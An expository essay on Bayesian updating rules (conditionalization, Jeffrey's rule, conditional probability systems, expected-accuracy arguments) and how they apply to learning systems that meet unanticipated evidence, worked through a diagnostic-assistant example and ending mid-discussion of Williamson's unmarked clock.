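# How learning systems should update their beliefs on evidence nobody anticipated

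## Credences, evidence and update rules

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly a learner should believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs. It represents a degree of belief as a *credence*, a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A learner's credences before a piece of evidence arrives are its *prior*, and its credences afterwards are its *posterior*. An *update rule* is a function that takes a prior and a piece of evidence and returns a posterior. Philosophers developed most of this with people in mind, especially scientists, but it also applies to software that revises probabilities as data come in. However, the usual theory assumes that someone can list in advance everything the learner might find out, and a system in open use receives inputs that nobody listed.

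Take a diagnostic assistant, a program that weighs the possible causes of some reported problem. It considers three causes, A, B and C, exactly one of which is at work, and gives them credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A test then rules out C. The standard Bayesian rule for this case is *conditionalization*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out as a short procedure: drop to zero every possibility the evidence excludes, multiply the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again, and recompute the credences in compound claims. So C goes to 0. A and B had 3/4 between them, and dividing each by 3/4 gives 2/3 and 1/3. As a formula, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

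$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)}$$

A is still twice as credible as B after the test. That seems right, since a test that only rules out C gives no reason to change the relative credibility of A and B.

### Which events have a credence

The formula applies to a set of possibilities, and an *event* is any collection of them to which the learner assigns a credence. The events must be closed under "not", "and" and "or", so three possible causes yield eight events, including the impossible event and the certain one. "Not C" is the event that contains A and B, and its prior credence is 3/4.

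Evidence rarely excludes a cause. Suppose the assistant instead receives a reading of raised temperature, which occurs with probability 0.2 if A is the cause, 0.8 if B is and 0.4 if C is. To use this reading, the assistant needs a finer set of possibilities that pairs each cause with the presence or absence of raised temperature, which makes six possibilities and 64 events. Multiplying each cause's prior by the matching probability gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. These sum to 0.4, the prior credence in the reading. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives new credences of 1/4 in A, 1/2 in B and 1/4 in C, so B is now the most probable cause.

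The prior contained every number in that calculation before the reading arrived, so conditionalization works only when the evidence is an event that already has a credence above zero. If the prior gave the reading a credence of 0, the formula comes out as 0/0. If the input comes from a sensor that nobody modelled, there is no P(E) to divide by.

Even when the evidence is ordinary, the result of updating depends heavily on the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wonders about the next one. Conditionalization alone doesn't settle whether her credence that it will be black should rise or fall, because different coherent priors give different answers. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly where there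 is no reason to do otherwise.

### How the evidence reaches the learner

A learner can find out in more than one way that C is not the cause, and the way matters. In the test above, the result is "not C" if the cause is A or B, and "C" if it is C. Those two results form a *partition*, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true in each possible state. A *learning situation* is a description of what evidence the learner would receive in each possible state. Zendejas Medina's *Just as Planned* calls the episode of learning an "experiment" and represents what the learner finds out in it by a function from possible worlds to propositions.

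In a variant of this case, a technician who knows the true cause replaces the test. She always names either B or C, and never the one that is to blame. If the cause is A, neither is to blame, so she flips a coin to choose. She names C. Conditionalizing on "not C" again gives credences of 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. But she was certain to name C if the cause was B, and had only an even chance of naming it if the cause was A. The prior credence that A is the cause and she names C is therefore 1/4, and so is the prior credence that B is the cause and she names C. An assistant that conditionalizes on "the technician named C" ends with a credence of 1/2 in each of A and B.

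The simpler calculation fails because the two things the technician might convey, "not B" and "not C", are both true when the cause is A, so they don't form a partition. Zendejas Medina calls evidence that avoids this problem *transparent*, meaning that the learner is certain in advance that it will learn E exactly when E is true. The test for C supplies transparent evidence. The technician's "not C" is opaque because it can be true without her conveying it.

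An assistant that records who said what can avoid the difficulty by taking the fuller event, the technician's naming of C, as its evidence. For a learner that can't do this, philosophers disagree about what to conditionalize on. Miriam Schoenfield showed that the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence, whereas Zendejas Medina defends conditionalizing on the evidence itself. Both sides grant that the best-known arguments for conditionalization originally covered only transparent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) lists a related assumption behind these arguments, that the evidence comes from a partition someone can specify in advance, which is a strong assumption for a system in open use.

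### Scoring credences

To compare update rules one needs a measure of how good a credence is, and the usual choice is its distance from the truth. The *Brier score* squares that distance. A credence of x in a claim costs (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false, so lower is better. (Philosophers often put a minus sign in front and speak of accuracy, which changes nothing of substance.)

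Suppose H has probability 0.75. A forecaster who states 0.75 has an expected Brier score of 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, where lower is better. One who states 0.9 has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21. In general, when the probability is p, the expected score for stating x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest only when x = p. The Brier score is therefore *strictly proper*, meaning that when expected scores are calculated using any probability function, that function alone has the best expected score.

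Many reasonable-looking measures lack this property. If the penalty is the unsquared distance, the expected penalty is 0.375 for stating 0.75 but only 0.25 for stating 1, so a program trained on it would learn to claim certainty. Weighting errors by their importance can also distort reports. If mistakes count three times as much when H is true, perhaps because H is a dangerous fault, the best report at a probability of 0.75 becomes 0.9. Ben Levinstein has pointed out that, in general, a measure is no longer strictly proper if the importance of a claim varies with the state of the world.

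James M. Joyce gives a philosophical argument for requiring scores to be strictly proper. If a score is not strictly proper, some probability function gives a rival an expected score at least as good as its own, so whoever holds that function could rationally switch to the rival without new evidence. Joyce adds that every probability function is the uniquely right response to some body of evidence, which makes such a switch irrational. That is a strong premise, and Alan Hájek has criticized the argument. For a designer, it may matter more that an improper score rewards a system for misstating its own probabilities.

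Graham Oddie objects that scoring rules like the Brier score give no credit for near misses. Suppose the true cause is C, and A is a very similar fault while B is nothing like it. Summed over the three causes, full confidence in A gets a penalty of 2 and an even split between A and B gets 1.5, although the confident answer might well lead to the better repair.

Applying the score to the test for C shows that a correct update can make credences less accurate. Before the test, the assistant's credences incur a penalty of 0.375 if the cause is A and 0.875 if it is B or C, which averages to 0.625 by its own prior. After a result of "not C", the penalty is 0.222 if the cause is A and 0.889 if it is B. After a result of "C", it is zero. The test therefore lowers the expected penalty from 0.625 to 0.333. But if the cause is B, the penalty rises slightly, from 0.875 to 0.889, even though the assistant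 has learned something true and updated correctly. One bad outcome therefore doesn't show that an update rule is flawed, and any standard for judging rules has to use an average or a guarantee over many cases. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) used the average and proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the unique rule that maximizes expected accuracy.

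### Expected changes of mind

A learner that can list what it might find out can also estimate how its credences are likely to change. The *martingale property* requires its current credence to equal the average of its possible next credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A credence of 0.6 is coherent with two equally likely next credences of 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6, but not with 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. A learner that expects its credence to rise to 0.7 on average has no good reason to keep it at 0.6 until then.

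The example depends on the two posteriors being equally likely. If the learner thinks 0.5 is three times as likely as 0.9, the average is 0.6, which is consistent with a prior of 0.6. Bas van Fraassen's Weak General Reflection Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic utility discusses, requires only that the prior be a mixture of the possible posteriors, with any weights. Richard Pettigrew has shown that if the prior is not such a mixture, another prior with another set of posteriors has a better combined score whatever turns out to be true.

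Conditionalization on a partition always has the martingale property. In the running example, A's credence of 1/2 will go to 2/3 with probability 3/4 and to 0 with probability 1/4, and the average is 1/2. The converse is false. An assistant that ignores all evidence has the property, and so does one that shifts its credence up or down by 0.2 on the toss of a coin. Checking for the property can catch a learner whose credences drift in a predictable direction, but it doesn't test whether the learner attends to the right things. The average also covers only the outcomes the learner has listed, so an input from outside the list has no weight in it.

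### What counts as an update in a deployed system

A *deployed learning system* is a trained system in use whose outputs change with new input. Language models, programs trained to predict text, are the main example. Their answers can change in several ways, most immediately through the context, the text a model takes as input for the current answer. If a user adds a note that C is excluded, the probabilities of the possible answers shift, but the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. The shift lasts only while the note is in the context.

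In retrieval, software searches for documents and places passages from them in the context. The search determines which documents the system receives, much as the technician chose which cause to name. A passage retrieved because the query mentioned B is different evidence from the same passage drawn at random, and a system that treats the two alike makes the same mistake as the simpler calculation.

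Engineers can also edit a chosen part of the network's weights directly to change its answer on a particular point, or train the model further on new examples, which changes many weights in small steps. Both kinds of change persist across conversations. The outcome of further training depends on the size of the steps, the order of the examples and the number of passes over them, none of which appears in the formula for conditionalization.

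In one sense, a language model with fixed weights only conditionalizes, since it assigns probabilities to strings of text, and its probability for an answer given a context is a conditional probability. But it conditions on the text having appeared, not on the text being true. A probability distribution over strings also does not automatically amount to a coherent set of credences about causes A, B and C. Whether a model's answers behave like such credences is an empirical question.

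A human expert who meets something baffling can stop and reconsider how to reason about it. The designer of a learning system has to decide in advance how it will handle such cases, because the weights, retrieval software and training procedure together determine an output for every input the system accepts, including inputs nobody anticipated. For most of those outputs, nobody is there to intervene.

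Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, distinguishes a plan to update from a disposition to update, and argues that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition. We naturally judge a plan by what happens when someone carries it out, including the effects of holding the resulting belief. In one of her examples, she will buy either a red or a spotted salamander, whichever you believe she will buy. A plan to be certain of "red" then guarantees a true belief, though the evidence doesn't favour red. Horowitz is writing about people, but the same worry applies to learning systems. If mechanics replace whatever part a diagnostic assistant blames and look no further, their records will tend to support its diagnoses. A designer plans how a system will update, but what the designer releases is a system disposed to update in some way, and the plan and the disposition may need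 to be judged differently.

Such a designer first needs a standard of correct updating that doesn't presuppose a list of the inputs. The familiar candidate is expected accuracy in one known learning situation. Meehan and Zhang propose adding up expected accuracy across different learning situations, and one could also ask for a guarantee that holds whatever the data turn out to be. The designer then needs to know how well the available rules, including conditionalization, meet the chosen standard when the evidence had little or no place in the prior. Someone also has to check the system that was actually built, and must work out what can be measured about its updating while the evidence it will meet is still unknown.

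## Improbable, impossible and inexpressible evidence

A prior can fail to anticipate evidence in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, any of the following could happen when a repair shop uses the diagnostic assistant.

1. A sensor reports a heavy vibration to which the assistant gave a probability of 1 in 100. This evidence is merely improbable.
2. A test rules out C, so the assistant's credence in C drops to 0. A photograph then shows part C burnt through. That evidence had probability zero.
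3. A vision network looks at a photograph and returns new probabilities for A, B and C, without any statement of what in the image moved them. The assistant's credences change, but it has no proposition to conditionalize on.
4. A mechanic reports that the fault occurs only in parts from one supplier, and the assistant's possibilities don't distinguish suppliers. Taking in the report requires awareness growth: the assistant has to start using a distinction that its credences never covered.
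5. The real cause is a wiring fault that nobody listed. A, B and C each give every reading some small probability, but none of them explains the pattern. This is misspecification, in which no hypothesis with positive prior probability is true.

One input can raise more than one of these problems. The assistant needs to add new possibilities to handle the unlisted supplier and the unlisted wiring fault. In the other three cases it can already represent the truth, so changing the update rule is a reasonable remedy to try.

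### Improbable evidence and a threshold for doubt

Conditionalization needs no special rule for improbable evidence. It divides by the evidence's prior probability, and dividing by 0.01 works as well as dividing by 0.4. A low probability counts against a prior only if the evidence was much more likely under some other prior. Low probability alone doesn't discredit a prior, since any particular hundred-word message was very improbable before someone typed it.

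The economist Pietro Ortoleva built a model on this idea in 2012. His agent has a set of candidate priors, a weight for each, and a threshold. It starts with the prior that has the greatest weight. If its current prior assigned new evidence a probability above the threshold, the agent conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise it multiplies each prior's weight by the probability it assigned to the evidence, adopts the prior with the largest product, and conditionalizes that one.

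Suppose the assistant has a routine prior and a second prior for the case where the shop has received a bad batch of part C. The threshold is 0.05, and the sensor reports the heavy vibration.

| | Routine prior | Bad-batch prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight beforehand | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the vibration | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Weight × probability | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Credences in A, B, C given the vibration | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

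The routine prior gave the vibration a probability of less than 0.05, so the assistant compares the products, switches to the bad-batch prior and ends with a credence of 0.8 in C. If it had kept the routine prior and conditionalized on the vibration, it would have ended with a credence of 0.8 in A.

The drawback is that the assistant's preferences are inconsistent over time. Before the vibration, it ranks "if there is a vibration, replace A" far above "if there is a vibration, replace C". Once the vibration occurs, it reverses this ranking. Someone who knows about the threshold can exploit this. She sells the assistant a bet that pays 1 if A is the cause, with a refund if there is no vibration. She charges 0.75, and the assistant values the bet at 0.80. If the vibration occurs, she buys the bet back for 0.15, which is more than the 0.10 the assistant now thinks it is worth, so the assistant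 loses 0.60. Beforehand, she also sells the assistant a second bet, which pays 0.20 if the vibration occurs, at its fair price of 0.002. With both bets, the assistant is sure to lose money, 0.402 if there is a vibration and 0.002 if there isn't.

An assistant could avoid all this by averaging the two priors by their weights at the start and conditionalizing the result. After the vibration, it would have credences of about 0.26 in A, 0.10 in B and 0.64 in C, with no threshold and no reversal of plans. The case for Ortoleva's model is partly descriptive, since people do seem to overreact to improbable news, and partly practical, since running one model until it fails takes less computation than running all of them at once. But if a designer applies the test to each input, the outcome depends on how the inputs are grouped. Two readings that each have probability 0.2, given what came before,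 both stay above a threshold of 0.05 if they arrive separately. If they arrive together, their joint probability is 0.04, and the assistant starts looking for a new prior.

### Evidence with probability zero

When P(E) is 0, the ratio formula P(H ∩ E)/P(E) gives only 0/0, so the learner's unconditional credences don't determine an answer.

A learner can easily end up with credences of zero. Conditionalization assigns zero to whatever the evidence excludes, and it can never reverse this because it only multiplies old credences by a factor. If a learner rules out C because a technician misread the test, no later evidence with positive probability will bring C back. Zeros also arise whenever a learner spreads its credence over a continuous quantity such as voltage, since each exact value then has probability zero. Statisticians handle that case by treating the reading as one member of a family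 of possible readings and working with densities, but this helps only with quantities that someone has modelled.

The obvious precaution is to give every possibility on the list at least a little credence. The output layer of a typical language model does roughly this by giving every token in its vocabulary a positive probability. However, a credence of one in a trillion may be nearly as hard to raise as a credence of zero.

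Another approach is to stop deriving conditional credences from unconditional ones. A *conditional probability system* has a separate probability function for every non-empty set of possibilities to which the evidence might confine the learner. Write μ<sub>F</sub> for the function that applies when the learner knows that the truth lies in F. For sets F″ ⊆ F′ ⊆ F, with F and F′ non-empty, the functions must satisfy

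$$\mu_F(F) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_F(F'') = \mu_{F'}(F'') \times \mu_F(F')$$

The left-hand condition makes the learner certain of its evidence. The right-hand condition is the ratio formula multiplied out, so the system agrees with conditionalization wherever F′ had positive probability. Where F′ had probability zero, both sides of that equation are zero for any μ<sub>F′</sub>, so the system supplies μ<sub>F′</sub> directly.

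For example, suppose the assistant has credence 2/3 in A, 1/3 in B, and zero in both C, which a test excluded, and D, a crack that the designers thought impossible. Its conditional probability system might also assign C probability 0.9 and D probability 0.1, given the set {C, D}. If an inspection then rules out both A and B, the assistant adopts those probabilities as its new credences.

*Lexicographic probabilities* put the same information in an ordered list of probability functions, here (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) followed by (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1). On learning E, the learner finds the first function that gives E positive probability and conditionalizes it on E. Every conditional probability system on a finite space is equivalent to such a list, with each possibility getting positive probability in exactly one function. In decisions, a later function only breaks ties left by earlier ones, so the danger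 of D can never outweigh even the smallest expected gain calculated from A and B. Unlike Ortoleva's agent, this learner keeps its current function when the evidence was merely very improbable.

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) use conditional probability systems to model an agent who is unsure what causes what. The possibilities she considers are causal models, each a set of equations giving the value of every variable in terms of others. She sets some variables, observes others, and discards every model that could not have produced what she saw. Then she reweights the remaining models by how probable each made the observation. If she currently gives all the remaining models zero probability, the observation is inexplicable to her. She then adopts the probability function that her system assigns to the set of remaining models, and reweights from there.

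In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, people hunt the snakes, which reduces the population from 1 to 0 and gives him a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. In the true model, the bounty also leads people to breed cobras, so the population rises to 2 and his utility is −5. He had been certain of his own model, so the result is inexplicable to him. He falls back on the true model and withdraws the bounty.

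This recovery is less impressive than it looks, because Halpern and colleagues stipulated that the governor's fallback was the truth. They describe the fallback as the analyst's account of how an agent will react, not as something the agent has in mind. So the formalism can represent a good reaction to inexplicable evidence but doesn't help a designer find one. The variables must also include "breeds snakes" from the outset. If no model in the system could have produced the observation, there is no function to fall back on.

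A fallback also does nothing until contrary evidence turns up. Halpern and colleagues' other example is a tribe whose members pray before dawn every day because they think the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never see anything their model can't explain. A repair shop that always replaces part A first could be in much the same position. Halpern and colleagues sketch an agent who assigns some probability to each action having an inexplicable result and some value to seeing one, so she has a reason to experiment.

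### Evidence that no proposition captures

Richard Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Looking at it changes an observer's credences in green, blue and violet from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. She has learned something, but she can't state a proposition that captures exactly what she saw. *Jeffrey's rule* therefore takes as its input the new credences over a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, and works out everything else from them:

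$$P_{\text{new}}(X) = \sum_i P_{\text{new}}(E_i)\, P_{\text{old}}(X \mid E_i)$$

Konek's *The Art of Learning* adapts another of Jeffrey's cases, with the same starting credences as the repair shop's assistant. A pathologist assigns three diagnoses credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The patient's probability of survival under these diagnoses is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, or 0.575 overall. After she looks at the cells under a microscope, her credences in the diagnoses change to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, though she may not know which features of the cells changed them. By Jeffrey's rule, the probability of survival becomes (1/3 × 0.4) + (1/6 × 0.6) + (1/2 × 0.9), or about 0.683. The repair shop's assistant could treat the output of its vision network in the same way.

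A limitation of the rule is that it takes the input numbers as final. If a second photograph yields 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 again, the assistant returns to the beliefs it started with, and the first photograph has no lasting effect.

Richardson's *Learning with Confidence* (2025) distinguishes such uncertain observations from definite observations that the learner only partly trusts. Suppose the assistant starts again from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and receives a note that C is excluded. One way to give the note a trust of 0.6 is to move 60% of the way from the old credences to the conditionalized ones, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Jeffrey's rule gives the same result if the input is a credence of 0.1 in C. Repeating that input changes nothing under Jeffrey's rule, but a second note with the same trust lowers the credence in C to 0.04. Richardson treats each step of neural-network training as a low-trust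 update of this kind. On that view, the number of times an example appears in the training data is in effect a measure of trust in it, intended or not.

### Rigidity

Jeffrey's rule never changes a credence conditional on a cell of the partition. Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that this property, called *rigidity*, has an awkward consequence. Suppose the lens of the shop's camera is smudged with probability 0.1, and a smudge has no bearing on whether A is the cause. A photograph raises the credence in A from 0.5 to 0.9. If the assistant then learns that the lens was smudged, it ought to lose some of that confidence. But rigidity on the partition {A, not A} keeps the probability of a smudge at 0.1 whether or not A is the cause, so the smudge is still irrelevant to A and the credence stays at 0.9. Konek argues that nearly every learning experience creates some such reason to doubt what was learned,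 so Jeffrey's rule almost never applies.

One defence is to choose a finer partition. The manuscript *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* points out that rigidity protects only the relation between whole cells and other propositions. So the cells can be conjunctions. The assistant begins with these credences and might shift to the following:

| | Before the photograph | After it |
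|---|---|---|
| A, smudged | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, clean | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Not A, smudged | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Not A, clean | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The credence in A is still 0.9, but news of a smudge would now lower it to 0.5. This answers the charge of inconsistency. The drawback, acknowledged in the manuscript, is that most of the interesting reasoning has gone into choosing the four inputs, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify how to choose them.

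J. Dmitri Gallow has proposed a different rule, in which the learner works out what its evidence would be under each background theory and averages the results. The simplest form of the rule never changes the learner's credences in the background theories. The manuscript's objection is that seeing a red hat should make the learner somewhat more confident that the lighting is red. Gallow's amended version raises or lowers the credence in a theory according to how well it predicted the evidence.

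Konek's own proposal is that, after an experience, the learner estimates the chance of having exactly that experience in each possible state and puts those chances into Bayes' theorem. If the pathologist estimates them at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 for the three diagnoses, she gets 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, as Jeffrey's rule did. If she thinks the chance under the first diagnosis is 0.6, she should end at 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8 instead of taking her first impression at face value. The chances can also differ between a smudged and a clean lens, so the learner can account for new reasons for doubt without special arrangements. For a machine, an engineer could estimate some of these chances by running the vision network on photographs of known faults, but this is harder for photographs unlike any in the collection.

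Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, directs the complaint at conditionalization. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and you learn that Al's or Betty's landed heads. Conditionalization gives a credence of 1/3 that both their coins landed heads, and 1/6 that all three did. Those credences are right if you only read on a sign that Al's and Betty's coins didn't both land tails. But if you saw one of those two coins land heads, couldn't tell whose it was, and never saw the other, the credences should be 1/2 and 1/4, because the unseen coin is as likely to be heads as tails. Yablo holds that you learned the same proposition in both cases, but that the sighting also gave you a hint about which fact made it true. Conditionalization can't use the hint, because it multiplies the probability of every way the proposition could be true by the same factor.

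His alternative, *active conditioning*, spreads credence over the facts that the learning event may have presented:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_m P_{\text{new}}(\text{event presented } m)\; P_{\text{old}}(H \mid \text{event presented } m)$$

In the coin case, the coin seen showing heads was either Al's or Betty's, with probability 1/2 each. Either way, the probability of three heads is 1/4, so the average is also 1/4.

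The Bayesian reply is that you learned something more specific, that the coin on the left landed heads, and that conditionalizing on this also gives 1/2 and 1/4. This is the same remedy as recording that the technician *named* C, and Yablo expects it. He grants that nothing is definitively wrong with the reply, but objects that the fuller proposition would often be too complicated for anyone to have had credences about beforehand, and that inventing one afterwards to fit the right answer explains little.

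For the single sighting, the Bayesian reply seems clearly enough. Yablo has a better case when you catch two glimpses of a coin showing heads and don't know whether it was the same coin. He puts the credence in two heads at 3/4 if you think it equally likely that the glimpses were of the same coin or of different coins. That is correct if those are your odds *after* the glimpses. If they were your odds beforehand, the glimpses are evidence of a single coin, since one coin shows heads with probability 1/2 and two coins both do with probability 1/4. The credence in two heads should then be 2/3. Active conditioning doesn't guard against confusing the earlier odds with the later ones, because its weights come from outside the rule, as they do in Jeffrey's.

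### Could it have been conditionalization?

If a learner's credences shift and nobody can state the evidence, it is hard to tell whether the learner responded to evidence at all. One test is to ask whether a learner with a richer set of propositions could have made the same shift by conditionalizing. The name for this is *superconditioning*. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that such a richer space exists if and only if there is some fixed number k such that, for every possibility ω,

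$$P_{\text{new}}(\omega) \le k \, P_{\text{old}}(\omega)$$

If the learner conditionalized on some E in a richer space, the old probability of ω was at least the probability of ω and E together, which is P(E) × P<sub>new</sub>(ω), so k can be 1/P(E). For the converse, one invents an E and gives it probability P<sub>new</sub>(ω) / (k × P<sub>old</sub>(ω)) in each possibility ω. The pathologist's credences in the three diagnoses changed by factors of 2/3, 2/3 and 2, so k is 2. If she conditionalizes on an invented proposition with probability 1/3, 1/3 and 1 under the three diagnoses, her old credences become her new ones.

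A finite space has only finitely many such factors, so one of them is the largest, and k exists unless the shift raised a credence from zero. The test is therefore very weak, since an assistant that picked its new credences with a random number generator would pass it, provided that it kept every zero credence at zero.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves a more demanding result about all the posteriors a learner might end up with. One can represent the whole set as conditionalization on a partition exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, which is van Fraassen's condition again. An assistant that raises its credence in C whatever photograph it receives would fail this condition. However, applying it requires a list of the possible posteriors, which someone who sees only a single update doesn't have. Some bad learners also meet the condition. Huttegger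 describes one with two possible posteriors, each of which gives probability 0.9 to the learner's having the other, and a suitable prior can easily be their average. He concludes that superconditioning is at best a necessary condition for rational learning, because the propositions in the richer space may be mathematical artefacts with no evidential content.

Konek adds three requirements: the proposition in the richer space must describe the experience the learner actually had, a single starting prior must account for the whole sequence of updates, and that prior must defer to the known chances. These requirements still permit many different estimates of the chances.

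Huttegger also discusses a model by Brian Skyrms that resembles a common picture of neural networks. In the model, an engineer sees an automaton's probabilities shift for no stated reason. At a lower level, the automaton is conditionalizing on propositions in its machine language, which the engineer can't read. Some systems may work this way, but on a finite space nearly any single shift in probabilities is compatible with this explanation. Anyone who claims that a network is Bayesian at a lower level therefore needs to identify the propositions and show that they are evidence for the network's conclusions.

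## Expected accuracy as the standard of correct updating

Whether conditionalizing could have produced a shift in credences matters only if there is a good reason to conditionalize. The most influential argument for conditionalizing comes from Greaves and Wallace, who compared updating plans by the accuracy a learner can expect from following them. Their argument has five premises.

1. Accuracy is the goal, so comfort or convenience gives the learner no reason to prefer one set of credences to another.
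2. The measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper.
3. The learner can list in advance the propositions it might learn, and these form a partition. It is also certain that whatever it learns will be true.
4. A plan assigns one set of credences to each piece of evidence, so the learner responds identically in any two states where it would learn the same thing.
5. The learner carries out its plan.

The fourth premise excludes the plan of becoming certain of whatever is true. That plan would be perfectly accurate, but nobody can follow it.

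### The proof

Let p be the prior, E₁, …, Eₙ the possible pieces of evidence, and qᵢ the credences that the plan prescribes after Eᵢ. Write I(qᵢ, s) for the inaccuracy of qᵢ in state s. Each state belongs to exactly one cell of the partition, so the plan's expected inaccuracy is

$$\sum_i \sum_{s \in E_i} p(s)\, I(q_i, s) \;=\; \sum_i p(E_i) \left[\, \sum_{s \in E_i} p(s \mid E_i)\, I(q_i, s) \right]$$

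The bracket is the expected inaccuracy of qᵢ, calculated with the conditional probabilities p(· | Eᵢ). By strict propriety, it is smallest exactly when qᵢ is p(· | Eᵢ). Changing qᵢ affects no other bracket, so the planner can minimize each one separately. The plan with the lowest total is therefore to conditionalize on whichever Eᵢ the planner learns.

In the running example, if the assistant conditionalizes on "not C", its credences become 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B, and its expected Brier penalty given that result is 0.444. If it planned to move to 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the expected penalty would be 0.480. Its plan for a result of "C" does not affect this comparison.

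A cell with prior probability zero has no weight in the sum, so every response to it scores equally well and the theorem does not determine which is best. The average also uses the learner's own prior, so the same proof shows that conditionalizing a foolish prior is the best plan as judged by that prior.

David Lewis's betting argument, which Zendejas Medina pairs with theirs, reaches the same conclusion without a measure of accuracy. It relies on the same kind of bets used to exploit the assistant with a threshold. A bookmaker can use them to guarantee that any learner loses money if its planned credence in H on learning E is lower than its present credence in H given E. If the planned credence is higher, the bookmaker reverses the bet on H. If the possible evidence forms a partition, only a learner that plans to conditionalize is safe from these bets.

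To set this up, the bookmaker has to know how the learner would respond to E, price a bet on E, and agree with the learner on whether E occurred. So the argument requires the same list of possible evidence as the accuracy theorem.

### When the possible pieces of evidence overlap

If a learner might learn only P, or might learn P and Q together, the propositions it might learn do not form a partition, because P and the conjunction can both be true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives an everyday example. You are about to turn on a radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without your hearing about it.

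Redescribing your evidence as "the radio station is reporting rain" doesn't guarantee that you learn it whenever it is true, since your radio may produce only static. Redescribing it as "I have the experience of hearing a report of rain" raises a similar problem, because you can fail to notice features of your own experience, such as the announcer's accent. To save the partition premise this way, there would have to be some class of propositions that you always learn when they are true, and you would have to be certain that you will never learn anything else. Schoenfield thinks a rational learner could doubt both.

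By contrast, the facts about *what you learn* always form a partition. Let L(E) stand for the proposition that E is the strongest proposition you learn. Exactly one L(E) is true, if learning nothing counts as one of the options. The Greaves and Wallace proof then applies with the L(E)s as the cells of the partition, and the best plan on learning E is to conditionalize on L(E). This plan agrees with ordinary conditionalization in every case only if the evidence is transparent.

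The Monty Hall problem shows the difference. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and you pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors, but never the one with the car. If he could open either, he tosses a coin. This time he opens door 3.

Suppose all you learn from this is that the car isn't behind door 3. Conditionalizing on that proposition gives credences of 1/2 each in doors 1 and 2. Schoenfield's rule conditionalizes on the fact that you learned it. You had an even chance of learning it if the car is behind door 1, and were certain to learn it if the car is behind door 2. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior of 1/3 gives 1/6 and 1/3, so after normalizing, your new credences should be 1/3 and 2/3. Your Brier penalty before the host acted, summed over the three doors, was 0.667. The plan to conditionalize on the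 proposition alone lowers the expected penalty to 0.5, and the plan to conditionalize on having learned it lowers it to 0.444.

The usual reply is to apply the remedy from the technician's case and take as evidence that the host *opened* door 3. Ordinary conditionalization then also gives 1/3 and 2/3. This is correct, but only a learner whose prior covers how the host behaves can do it.

A learner that updates only on the bare proposition incurs a slightly higher penalty and, worse, violates the martingale property, because its credence in door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) describes Bernhard Salow's method for using this flaw to delude yourself. Suppose you would like to believe that you are popular, and your credence is 1/3. A friend who knows the truth hides a ball under the middle one of three cups if you are popular,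 and under an outer cup chosen by a coin toss if you are not. He then shows you an empty outer cup. If you update only on the fact that this cup is empty, your credence rises to 1/2 whichever cup he shows you. Further rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, although everything you learned was true. An assistant that takes true reports at face value can be manipulated in the same way by anyone who chooses which truths it receives.

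Schoenfield's result extends to evidence that isn't a proposition. If a vision network shifts the assistant's credences in A, B and C, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on the fact that this shift occurred. This plan is close to Konek's proposal and will generally be more accurate than Jeffrey's rule.

The drawback is that the learner must always be certain of what it has learned. *Externalists* about evidence deny that rationality requires such certainty. They think a learner can have evidence without being able to tell that it does.

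### Learners that make mistakes

Aaron Bronfman suggested comparing only the rules that the learner can competently carry out. Schoenfield objects that the result would be messy and different for every learner, far from the idealized theory that Greaves and Wallace had in mind. This objection has little force for someone building a particular system. *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022) also shows that the result is not messy in simple cases.

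They distinguish following a rule from planning to follow it. In their model, the learner makes a guess t about which state it is in and adopts the credences its plan prescribes for t. Any plan is allowed, even the plan to be certain of the truth, but a plan's score now takes into account the learner's mistaken guesses.

The main example is Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock. It has a single hand that is equally likely to be at any of twelve positions. When the hand is at n, a learner that glances at it guesses n − 1, n or n + 1, with probability 1/3 each. It is natural to say that the glance gives the learner the evidence that the hand is at one of those three positions.

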